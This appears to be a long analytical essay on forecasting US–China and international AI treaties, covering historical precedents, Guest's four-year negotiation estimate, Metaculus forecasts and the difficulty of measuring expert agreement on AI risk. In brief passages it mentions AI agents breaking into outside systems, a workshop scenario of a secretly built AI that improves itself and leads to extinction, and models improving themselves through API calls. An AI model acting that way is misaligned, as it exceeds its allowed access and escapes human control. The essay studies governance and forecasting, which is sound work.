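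A reader commenting on Pielke's essay quoted a former Dutch environment minister, who said in 1988 that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and that you could put them all in one room. Even fewer companies develop the most capable AI systems, but they have no obvious substitute to sell if a treaty bans those systems, and the leading country in AI opposes limits. A cheap and reliable way to make advanced AI safe might help an AI treaty as the new refrigerants helped the Montreal Protocol, because developers would lose less by complying.

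### Climate: strong agreement, weak commitments

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C. Thirteen years later, in 1992, governments adopted a framework convention on climate change that set no binding limits on emissions. The UN's climate panel first wrote of a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, so here too a treaty came before a firm statement from the experts.

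The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and it did not enter into force until 2005. The Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015, aims to hold warming well below 2°C, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026). Each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. By 2015, nearly all scientific abstracts that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to human activity. Governments moved from binding targets to voluntary ones while the evidence grew stronger.

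The results are poor. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that keeping every national pledge would lower this only to 2.6°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). On the UN report's lowest path, emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The pledges would cut them by 11–15%, about a quarter to a third of what is needed.

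The United States has also left the Paris Agreement. The UN's analysts then stopped counting the American pledge, which made the gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve look narrower. Forecasters who judge AI governance by a single indicator could similarly mistake a setback for progress.

Climate treaties may have prevented some warming, though nobody knows what emissions would have been without them. But agreement among scientists hasn't been enough to produce commitments that match the danger. Fossil fuels power most of the world economy, so limiting them costs far more than replacing a refrigerant did. If the economy comes to depend on AI as heavily, limiting it late could also be expensive, though a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would affect far fewer companies.

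### Autonomous weapons: experts in favour, no treaty

In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. States have discussed such weapons for 14 years, and in November 2026 they agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

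This open letter, like later ones, doesn't establish a consensus. But even if all researchers had agreed, a treaty might not have followed, because Russia and the United States can each block one in these talks and, as CNA reports, want more freedom to develop the weapons.

Armed forces also have their own weapons experts, so AI researchers have less authority on this subject than atmospheric chemists had on ozone. A researcher can tell a general that a targeting system will make mistakes, and the general can answer that soldiers make them too. They are then disagreeing about military advantage and the laws of war, which researchers can't settle with their knowledge of neural networks.

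Delay makes a ban harder because once an army relies on a weapon, it has to give up something it already owns, not just forgo buying it. Activists say armed forces in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike without human control, though not widely. A treaty limiting advanced AI would face the same difficulty if states waited until their armed forces and largest companies depended on the technology.

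### Do experts have to agree first?

The Montreal Protocol was adopted before experts agreed that the damage was already happening, so that kind of agreement isn't necessary for a treaty. Experts do agree about climate change, but no treaty with strong limits has followed, so agreement isn't sufficient for one either. Agreement could still double the chance of a treaty, but three cases are too few to tell whether it does.

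Haas (1992) offers a theory of when experts matter in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. He describes an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals whose expertise gives them an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

Such networks gain influence when officials are uncertain. A government that doesn't understand a problem may not know which policy would serve its own interests, so it asks experts. They can then explain the causes, propose measures and rule out alternatives, and their colleagues abroad may be giving other governments the same advice. Haas adds that officials often ask only after a crisis, although a scientific discovery can also prompt them.

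The theory fits ozone well, since few politicians had a view about stratospheric chlorine before scientists advised them. It also helps explain the failure to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, where the major military powers think they already know their interests. Haas accepts that the international balance of power limits what experts can achieve, and that politics tends to decide the outcome when experts disagree. Officials can even use expert advice to justify waiting.

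A few hundred well-placed people could qualify as an epistemic community even if most of their colleagues had no opinion. If Haas is right, Shah's threshold of half of AGI researchers could be a poor predictor of a treaty, and forecasters should focus more on whether the experts that governments consult agree with each other.

AI safety researchers meet only part of the definition. They share the aim of preventing a catastrophe and, broadly, a theory of how one might happen, but not a policy, since some campaign to ban superintelligence while others work for the companies trying to build it. Governments can also easily find equally qualified AI researchers who think the danger is remote.

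The case studies that Haas introduces include ones on arms control, whaling, food aid and banking rules. They mostly concern policies that governments adopted, so they can't show how often similar networks of experts failed. Forecasters who use past treaties to predict future ones have the same problem.

### How Guest arrived at four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest estimated how long the United States and China would take to agree on limits to dangerous AI training. The agreement would prohibit training runs that were highly likely to produce powerful systems with the wrong goals. Inspectors and mechanisms built into computer chips would check compliance. Guest gave at least a 40% chance that the agreement would start as something less formal than a treaty.

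Guest thought such an agreement could not be reached before a risk awareness moment, when concern about AI becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* counts a measure as extreme if it is politically unthinkable beforehand or very burdensome, perhaps costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He preferred this concept to a "warning shot" because it leaves open what alarms people and whether their concern grows suddenly or gradually.

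Guest gave a 90% chance that the agreement would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a 60% chance that it would also require one among the general public. The ozone case gives some reason to doubt that the public has to be alarmed. According to Pielke, ozone depletion ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems in an American poll taken a few months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. But restricting CFCs required much smaller sacrifices from voters and companies than stopping the most advanced AI training would.

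To estimate the wait after a risk awareness moment, Guest started with five reference classes of past agreements and weighted each by how relevant he thought it was.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | When the clock starts | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Formal talks begin | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Formal talks begin | 0.78 |
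| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal | 0.96 |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.54 |

Leaving out the safeguards agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building any, lowers the average from about 4.5 years to about 3.3. The other four classes carry 80% of the weight and contribute 2.66 years, so their average is 2.66 ÷ 0.8.

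There is a good argument for leaving them out, because a country negotiating inspections with an international agency, under a treaty it has already joined, is in a quite different position from two rivals bargaining over whether to limit themselves. The argument for keeping them is that Guest's agreement also depends on intrusive inspection, and these are the only cases in the table that are mainly about inspection. They should probably get less weight than Guest gave them in a forecast of when an AI agreement will be signed, but more in a forecast of when verification will work.

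The classes also measure different periods. Guest described the average as the time from the start of formal negotiations to a signed agreement, but the classes he timed from the start of formal talks carry only 30% of the weight. He timed the safeguards class to the agreement's entry into force and the others to signature. The classes overlap too, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate classes would, as Guest acknowledged. SALT I, the first Soviet–American agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, belongs to two of them, and the multilateral security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements.

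Guest then adjusted the average for AI. He thought talks could go faster, mainly because frightened leaders would be unusually motivated, but also because AI tools might help negotiators find compromises and advocates could prepare proposals in advance. Other factors could slow talks. AI is somewhat harder to verify than many nuclear weapons, states seem to make fewer agreements than they did during the Cold War, and leaders might deliberately go slowly while they learned which safety measures work. He settled on about four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% range of two to eight years.

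He gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or states would mostly be following it informally. This looks optimistic for a formal treaty. The Montreal Protocol took more than 15 months to enter into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, took until April 1997. Informal compliance could be quicker, but only if each side trusted the other before inspections began.

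### What are the odds that talks begin?

The four-year estimate applies only if the United States and China negotiate seriously. Guest estimated the chance of this assuming that elites and the public in both countries had already experienced a risk awareness moment and that at least ten full-time specialists were pushing hard for the agreement. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would informally agree on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow.

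60% × 70% = 42%, or about 40%

Guest defined serious negotiations as ones that would eventually succeed unless an AI catastrophe, or a point of no return, came first. His 40% is therefore close to a forecast that talks will succeed, not just that they will take place. Observers can't check it while talks are under way, because only an agreement would show that the talks were serious in this sense.

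Quoting "four years" without the 40% makes an agreement sound much more likely than Guest thought it was. If four years is the median for talks that succeed, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of the risk awareness moment is half of 40%, or 20%. If 95% of successful talks would finish within eight years, the chance of an agreement by then is about 38%. These figures leave out the chance of a catastrophe during the talks and assume that the risk awareness moment happens.

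The 60% and 70% come from Guest's own judgement. He looked for data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. The least certain number in his forecast therefore has no base rate behind it.

### The treaties that never happened

All five of Guest's reference classes include only concluded agreements. They omit talks that failed or are still going on, which makes treaty-making look faster than it is.

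Suppose states have held six sets of talks. Four produced a treaty after three years each, and two are still open after 14 years. The finished talks took three years on average, but all six lasted a total of 4 × 3 + 2 × 14 = 40 years. That is one treaty for every ten years of talks, so if the chance of success is the same every year, the average wait is about ten years.

The correction greatly changes a forecast. With a constant yearly chance of success, new talks would have about a 74% chance of producing a treaty within four years if the average wait is three years, but about a 33% chance if it is ten years.

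The assumption of a constant chance may be wrong. In the example, every treaty arrived after exactly three years, and none followed in the next 11. Some talks seem to succeed quickly, while others may never succeed. If so, a forecaster should give new talks about a 67% chance of success after three years and leave the remaining 33% for much later or never. An estimate of "about ten years" would also be misleading, because hardly any talks would end around then.

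Guest's method partly avoids the problem because he estimated the chance that talks succeed separately from how long successful talks take, and past successes are the natural comparison for the second estimate. But leaving out talks that are still open biases the average downwards, since some of them may succeed late. If one of the two open negotiations in the example produced a treaty in its 20th year, the average for successful talks would rise from three years to (12 + 20) ÷ 5, or 6.4 years.

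Correcting the real figures would require a list of failed and unfinished talks, and it isn't obvious what belongs on it. If we measure from the start of formal negotiations, the 14 years of discussions about autonomous weapons don't count, although they are among the closest precedents for an AI treaty. It would be better to measure from the first written proposal, as Guest does for the two multilateral classes, and to include every proposal, successful or not. No one seems to have done this, so four years is best read as the time a treaty takes when talks succeed.

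### Would an agreement come in time?

Guest left open how likely a risk awareness moment was and whether enough time would remain after it. A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer both questions. It covered only policy elites, partly because an influential study of 1,779 American policy issues had found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Other researchers have disputed that finding.

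The report gave a 44% chance that American elites were already having a risk awareness moment when it was written. For Chinese elites, it gave 54% in one place and 57% in another. If the moment had not yet come, the report gave a 60% chance (range 48–72%) that it would come by 2026. This forecast was mainly about the United States, although according to the report, similar trends could affect China at about the same time.

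Together, the American figures imply about a 78% chance of a risk awareness moment among American elites by 2026, which is higher than the 60% figure alone. The chance that the moment had already come is 44%, and 60% of the remaining 56% adds another 34 percentage points.

The report's main conclusion was that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time to put Guest's agreement in place before it stopped being useful. It used Guest's figure of four years for the negotiations, although its author would otherwise have expected only one or two, and added six to 12 months for oversight to start working. The deadline depended mostly on when transformative AI would arrive, which the report defined as software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. A review of forecasts had put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2045.

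The author admitted not explaining how these estimates support the conclusion, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a risk awareness moment comes in 2026, four years of talks and up to a year of preparation would lead to working oversight in about 2031. If the chance that transformative AI has arrived rises steadily from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2045, it is 22% by 2031, which leaves a 78% chance that oversight would come in time. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of a risk awareness moment gives a 47% chance of timely oversight.

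That is only the chance of having enough time to reach an agreement. If Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations also applies, the result falls to about 19%. Readers could easily mistake the Bristol figure for a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree in time, which is roughly twice what the two forecasts imply together.

### Did the risk awareness moment come by 2026?

The 60% forecast is due now or will be soon, depending on whether "by 2026" means by the start of the year or by its end. The second reading gives the forecast a better chance of coming true.

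Several events make a yes more likely. In June the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, which could easily have cost enough to count as very burdensome. After AI agents broke into outside systems that summer, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Washington and Beijing then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in November Trump said that both he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails.

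But it is unclear whether the June suspension counts as evidence. A government that feared losing control of a model would have little reason to stop only foreigners from using it. Guest's definition also covers extreme risks from misuse, however, so the suspension would count if officials feared that foreigners would use the models to cause a catastrophe, but not if they only wanted to keep an advantage over China.

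Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American developers, and the White House accord is voluntary. Both are evidence that the present administration has not had a risk awareness moment. An incident channel is neither unthinkable nor very expensive. If the moment requires binding limits on American training runs to have become politically possible, the administration has probably not reached it yet. Some company leaders may well have had one, but the Bristol forecast was about policymakers.

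The forecast looks good or bad depending on the verdict. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't, while an uninformed guess of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecast therefore did better than guessing only if the moment came, though a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

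Further news from 2026 is unlikely to settle the matter, because the definition depends on what governments could do. If a government took an extreme measure out of fear of AI, that would show that such measures were possible, but inaction wouldn't show that they were impossible, because Guest's definition explicitly allows for leaders considering them and deciding against them. "Policy elites" is also too vague to score, since the president, the Senate and the security agencies could each give a different answer and nobody has named a judge to choose between them.

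The 60% forecast also applied only if no risk awareness moment had come by the time of the report. The report's author gave a 56% chance that none had come in the United States. Deciding whether one had would require judging the mood in Washington in 2023 by the same vague definition.

A forecaster could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether, before a stated date, the US government will order a developer to stop a training run, citing extreme risk. This would miss a government that was frightened enough to act but chose not to. However, two people who disagreed about the answer could settle it by reading the order.

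## What have forecasters predicted about AI treaties, and how have they fared?

Forecasting websites specialise in questions that can be settled by checking a public document, and Metaculus has several about AI treaties. The two with the longest record are about whether the United States and China will have signed, or be party to, a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" by a given date.

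| Date of copy | Question | Forecasters | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | Party to | Not shown | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| 26 December 2024 | Signed | Not shown | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| 22 January 2025 | Signed | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| 4 July 2025 | Party to | Not shown | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August–October 2025 | Signed | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| 15 October 2025 | Party to | 22 | 16% | 25% | Not shown |
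| 4 June 2026 | Probably signed | 31 | 12% | 36% | 45% |

By June 2026, Metaculus was using the short title "US-China AI Treaty" for the question in the last row. It has the same number of comments as the question about signing.

### Would a signed treaty be ratified?

The late-2024 Metaculus forecasts for being party to a treaty, divided by the Metaculus forecasts for signing one, give the share of signed treaties that would bind both countries by the same date:

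20 ÷ 35 = 57% for 2030

37 ÷ 70 = 53% for 2040

The pair therefore implies that a signed treaty had slightly better than even odds of binding both countries by the same deadline. The odds of eventual ratification would be higher, because a treaty signed in 2039 would have little time to be ratified before 2040. If ratification always took five years, the odds would be the 2040 figure for being party to a treaty divided by the 2035 figure for signing one, or 64%. The same calculation one step earlier (30 ÷ 35) gives 86%.

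Slightly better than even odds is believable, since the United States signed both SALT II and the Kyoto Protocol and ratified neither. But the estimate comes from two small crowds, which may have had few members in common. In January 2025 only 19 people had answered the Metaculus question about signing. Suppose the middle five answers were 20, 25, 35, 40 and 45%, so the median was 35%. Two new low answers would lower the median to 25% and raise the implied chance of ratification from 57% to 80%, even if nobody changed their mind. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so a newcomer can move the published figure even further.

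### The fall since 2024

The forecasts for 2030 have gone down on both questions. The chance of being party to a treaty barely changed at first, and was still 19% on Metaculus in July 2025. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists the two questions together, later showed 16%, with 26% for signing. The latest figure, 12% for what is probably the question about signing, comes from a list beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*

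Some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had become more pessimistic, because less time was left. A 35% chance over the five years from January 2025 is equivalent to a steady chance of about 8.3% a year. At that rate, the chance over the roughly 3.6 years left in June 2026 would have been 27%, so the passing of time explains about eight points of the 23-point fall. The other 15 points must come from forecasters changing their minds or new ones joining, and at least 12 of the 31 forecasters had joined since January 2025.

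The forecasters seem to have moved their expected date for a treaty back more than they have given up on one. The forecasts in the 2025 copy implied a 19% chance of a treaty in the five years after 2030 if none was signed before then ((40 − 26) ÷ (100 − 26)). By June 2026, that chance had risen to 27% ((36 − 12) ÷ (100 − 12)). This would make sense if they expected a later American president to be more willing to sign, though 31 people are too few to provide much evidence for that explanation.

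The June forecasts predate that summer's incidents and the September summit, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to either. Anyone who read the question closely would have had little reason to raise their forecast much after the summit, because an incident channel would not count as a treaty.

### Forecasts with larger crowds

More people have answered some stricter questions. In June 2026, 110 Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. On another Metaculus question, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the two countries would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The second estimate is higher despite the earlier deadline, perhaps because an agreement can be less formal than a treaty. Both figures are consistent with the 12% for a treaty that merely controls or monitors development,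 and they deserve more weight. But the individual forecasts are not fully independent, because Metaculus users can usually see the crowd's estimate before they enter their own. The readers who answered LessWrong's poll on researchers' agreement could also see the crowd's estimate first.

Forecasters were equally doubtful about autonomous weapons. In October 2025, 48 people answering Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign before 2031. The Geneva conference of November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate, which gives no reason to think this forecast was too low.

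Forecasters have been much more hopeful about new institutions. They put the chance that a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members would exist before 2029 at about 46% in September 2025, 40% in mid-October and 49% in June 2026. A copy of Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stamped July 2026 showed 35%, but it counts 86 forecasters, fewer than June's 90, so it may show an earlier state of the page. Either way, the forecast has moved up and down without a clear trend. Users listed American opposition to safety agreements among the factors against such an organisation, but Canada, France and Germany could found one without the United States.

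The forecasts for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are harder to believe. In late 2024, the 69 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) gave a 50% chance that an agency to oversee transformative AI would exist before 2030. The middle half of their answers ran from 20% to 65%. In June 2026 the forecast was still 47%, with 87 forecasters. A list beside Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*, dated the same day, showed 42% for the same question with 86 forecasters, so the figure can move by five points when the number of forecasters barely changes.

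President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957, about three and a half years later. In June 2026, the same amount of time remained before 2030. To meet that deadline, an AI agency would have had to start immediately and move as fast as the IAEA did, without the American sponsorship the IAEA had. Guest's estimate of four years from alarm to signature also makes 2030 look early. A forecast of 47% is therefore far too high, unless the question's judge accepts something much weaker than the IAEA.

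### The AI Pathways workshop

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with about 20 people. Some were Metaculus' professional forecasters and the rest were specialists in AI or AI policy. Will Aldred's report for Metaculus (2023) gives the median forecasts, but only five or six people on average answered each question, and Aldred describes the results as having "low to moderate resilience".

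The organisers began with four stories about 2030:

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has stopped AI at about the level of GPT-5, after minor disasters and a consensus among experts.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and a body like the IAEA prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and the human population begins to fall.
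- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly builds a system that improves itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The specialists then listed developments that would lead towards each story, and the teams turned the most important ones into questions. This method ties each forecast to a reason for caring about it, unlike a list of unrelated questions. The participants who developed the pause story imagined terrorists using AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, followed by an American-led treaty on large training runs. In their story, China resists at first, then complies to keep its access to computer chips. Companies have since gone well past GPT-5, so such a pause would now mean withdrawing systems that people already use.

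| Event | Deadline | Median forecast | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% | Open |
| US requires reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Arguably happened in 2023 |
| US restricts computing capacity | 2027 | 15% | None before 2026 |
| US enforces firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% | Open |
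| Three of the largest laboratories jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | 2027 | 50% | Disputable |

The forecast about reporting did worst. In October 2023, about six months after the workshop, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above a certain size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so a single one doesn't show that the forecasters were careless. The order does show how quickly a government can act when it doesn't need the agreement of a legislature or another country.

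Judges could disagree about whether the predicted joint commitment happened. Several of the largest developers signed the White House accord in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and may not count as constraining development. The participants also gave Sam Altman of OpenAI about a 25% chance of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025. He called for slower development in 2026, which is too late to count. A forecaster who expected him to change his mind but got the date wrong would get the same score as one who gave the same probability for no good reason.

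### How much can the rules settle?

People who write forecasting questions try to prevent such arguments with detailed rules. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a play-money betting market, sets four conditions. The agreement must halt the training of frontier systems beyond a threshold or impose strict limits meant to prevent AGI. It must apply to general systems, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone wouldn't count. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against everyone else. It must also include real enforcement, such as inspections or control of chips, and if the intention to enforce is unclear, the answer is "no".

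Other markets have much looser criteria. Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* asks about a body modelled on the IAEA, but doesn't require the United States or China to ratify it. The judge relies on at least two authoritative news reports. The market could therefore resolve "yes" if a few small countries set up such a body, even if it didn't affect any leading developer.

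Detailed rules can also be ambiguous in unexpected places. Under the rules of one Manifold market on official US–China talks, "near-identical" statements count as a joint statement if both governments release them within 24 hours and they refer to a common agreement. In September 2026 both governments described the same dialogue and incident channel, but only the US called the subject "super intelligence". Traders who read both texts could disagree about whether they were nearly identical.

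Money makes these disputes more bitter. *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that people had bet more than $345 million on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal. In June 2026 both countries announced an agreement that referred to a permanent end to military operations, but it reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and nobody had signed a formal document. The decision on whether it counted as a permanent peace deal went to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. An announcement of "minimum guardrails" for AI could easily cause a similar dispute.

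### Why "no" is an easy forecast

The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Biden's order counts, the workshop's 15% forecast scores (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score. We compare forecasters by their average score over many questions, since a good score on one question may be luck.

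Metaculus users gave a 1% chance to a US–China treaty before 2025. There was no treaty, so the forecast's squared error was (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001, where zero is perfect. The forecast was also very easy, since the two governments weren't negotiating a treaty. The site's own scores reflect both the accuracy and the ease. On the question about being party to a treaty, the Metaculus crowd earned a baseline score of 98.2, where 100 is the maximum and a forecast of 50% earns zero, but its peer score, which compares forecasters with each other, was only 1.0.

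A long run of correct forecasts can hide an inability to predict a change. Suppose two people forecast every year whether a treaty will be signed that year, and the first signing comes in the tenth year.

| Forecaster | Years 1–9 | Year 10 | Average score after nine years | Average score after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.025 |

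For nine years, Ann's score is 100 times better than Ben's. Anyone choosing an adviser in the ninth year would therefore pick Ann for the tenth, the only year in which the advice matters. All the resolved forecasts about a US–China treaty come from years like the first nine, so we can't use them to tell which forecasters resemble Ben.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

In a conditional question on Metaculus, 11 people estimated the chance of a US–China AI treaty in two cases. They gave 1% if the United States banned the video app TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. Metaculus ruled that the condition had been met, so it annulled the 5% forecast, and it resolved the 1% forecast as "no". Together, the forecasts suggested that a ban or forced sale would make a treaty less likely, but nobody can test this because only one of the two cases happened.

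Planners still want conditional forecasts because they have to compare policies before choosing one. The AI Pathways participants considered rules to stop language models from calling themselves through an API, the interface other software uses to access a model. They gave a 90% chance that models would improve themselves in this way without such rules, and a 67% chance with them. If the rules cause the whole difference, raising the chance of adopting them by ten percentage points lowers the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Aldred reports a 7% chance that the United States would adopt the rules by 2027.

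The same participants gave a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. They thought such a catastrophe would make politicians act. But rapid progress in AI could cause both the catastrophe and the limits, in which case the gap between the two forecasts would be a poor measure of the catastrophe's own effect. Their definition of a catastrophe was also partly political, since it required a disaster that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Governments that are already worried about AI are more likely both to make such statements and to regulate.

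### Waiting until 2040

Metaculus won't score its forecasts for 2040 until 1 January 2040, but someone deciding this year whether to work on a treaty needs to know now whether the forecasters are reliable. A treaty that arrives in 2040 would also be too late for many of the plans that depend on it.

One way around this is to have people predict what the community forecast will be on a nearby date. In early September 2025, Metaculus users gave a 43% chance that the community's estimate for the new G7 organisation would be above 52% eight days later, and it was not (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11*, 2025). Such questions can be scored quickly, but people score well by predicting the Metaculus crowd, which could be wrong about the organisation for years.

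Forecasting the steps towards a treaty is more useful than forecasting the treaty itself. By the end of 2028 we could know whether Washington and Beijing had opened negotiations, agreed on a shared threshold for reporting incidents, or let anyone inspect a training run. A forecaster who gives a 45% chance of a signed treaty before 2040 should be able to give a probability for each of these steps. If none of them happens and the forecaster still says 45%, the forecast probably had little basis.

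AI systems could make many such forecasts cheaply. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that the next problem is learning how well this success carries over to other kinds, including conditional ones. Hundreds of AI runs could replace a crowd of 22 volunteers, which would remove much of the noise. But the systems' record comes from questions that resolve quickly, and nobody can yet score their forecasts of a treaty due in 2040 either.

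## Why are these events harder to forecast than technical capabilities?

Forecasters can often check a prediction about an AI model's test score within months, but they may have to wait decades to check one about a treaty. Even then, they may be unable to check a prediction about what researchers believe. This is because forecasting involves two separate tasks, predicting whether and when an event will happen and measuring whether it has happened.

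A score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI systems, is usually easy to measure because anyone with access to the model can run the tasks and count the successes. The score is also fairly easy to predict a few months ahead, because developers release models often enough to show a trend. A treaty's entry into force is even easier to measure, since anyone can look up how many states have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. But the list of ratifications doesn't help predict whether Iceland will ratify it next spring or in 2031.

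Agreement among researchers is hard to measure. Shah's test calls for interviews with 2,000 people, and nobody has carried out even one round. A forecaster could correctly predict the year in which a majority will agree and never find out. Poor measurement also makes prediction harder, because a forecaster who doesn't know what share of researchers agree this year or agreed last year has no trend to extend.

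### Why is agreement hard to measure?

There is no standard measure of agreement about AI risk, and some answers don't fit the usual measures, such as a median risk estimate. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others called it low, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A third group said too little is known to give any estimate.

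Suppose 15 of the 50 researchers had given high figures for AI risk, 15 had given low figures and 20 had given none. The worried researchers would be half of those who gave a figure but 30% of those asked, so the measured level of agreement would depend on whether non-answers were counted. Benchmarks rarely have this problem, because a model that gives no answer fails the task.

Writers also confuse what the percentages measure. LEAP's average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress", but the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this as "only a 23% chance" that it would happen. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave each of 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a single 10% chance of catastrophe. That is too low, because if each risk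 has more than a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe must also be above 10%. It would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, but they aren't independent, so the experts' figures don't imply a chance that high.

Some survey answers may not reflect settled beliefs. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result. But it also means that some of the 5% answers came from people who had barely considered the subject and might have given a different number a week later.

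Measuring opinion can also be very slow. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results of its fourth survey. By contrast, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI published its own report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If a majority of researchers came to agree in January 2027, and a survey that month took as long to publish as the fourth survey did, forecasters would not learn of the agreement until October 2028.

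This delay is avoidable. Grace and colleagues released a paper on the previous wave about three months after surveying the researchers. Finding people, inviting them and sending reminders still takes weeks, so a survey will never be as quick as a model test, but it could easily be quick enough for an event that unfolds over years.

The content of the agreement can also change. Shah left one concern, inner alignment, out of his 2020 test because safety researchers had not agreed on its importance. Suppose they agree by 2030 that it is important, and Shah adds it to the test. If 55% of AGI researchers pass the old version and 40% pass the new one, a majority agrees by the 2020 standard but not by the 2030 one. Keeping the original list of concerns would make results comparable over time, but researchers might then have to understand a concern that specialists had abandoned.

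Researchers also know that other people will use their answers. In Palisade's video interviews about the dangers of AI, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania. An employee might exaggerate the danger to make the company's product sound powerful, or play it down to protect the company from regulation. An academic might do either to protect a research budget. Anonymity removes the personal consequences of an answer, but respondents can still tailor their answers to produce the headline they want.

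### Why are treaties and agreement hard to predict?

There are few past cases of either event. The nearest precedent for researchers agreeing to pause their own work may be the 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading biologists proposed the moratorium, and most of the field observed it until a 1975 conference replaced it with safety guidelines. This shows that such agreement is possible, but one case is too few to calculate a base rate.

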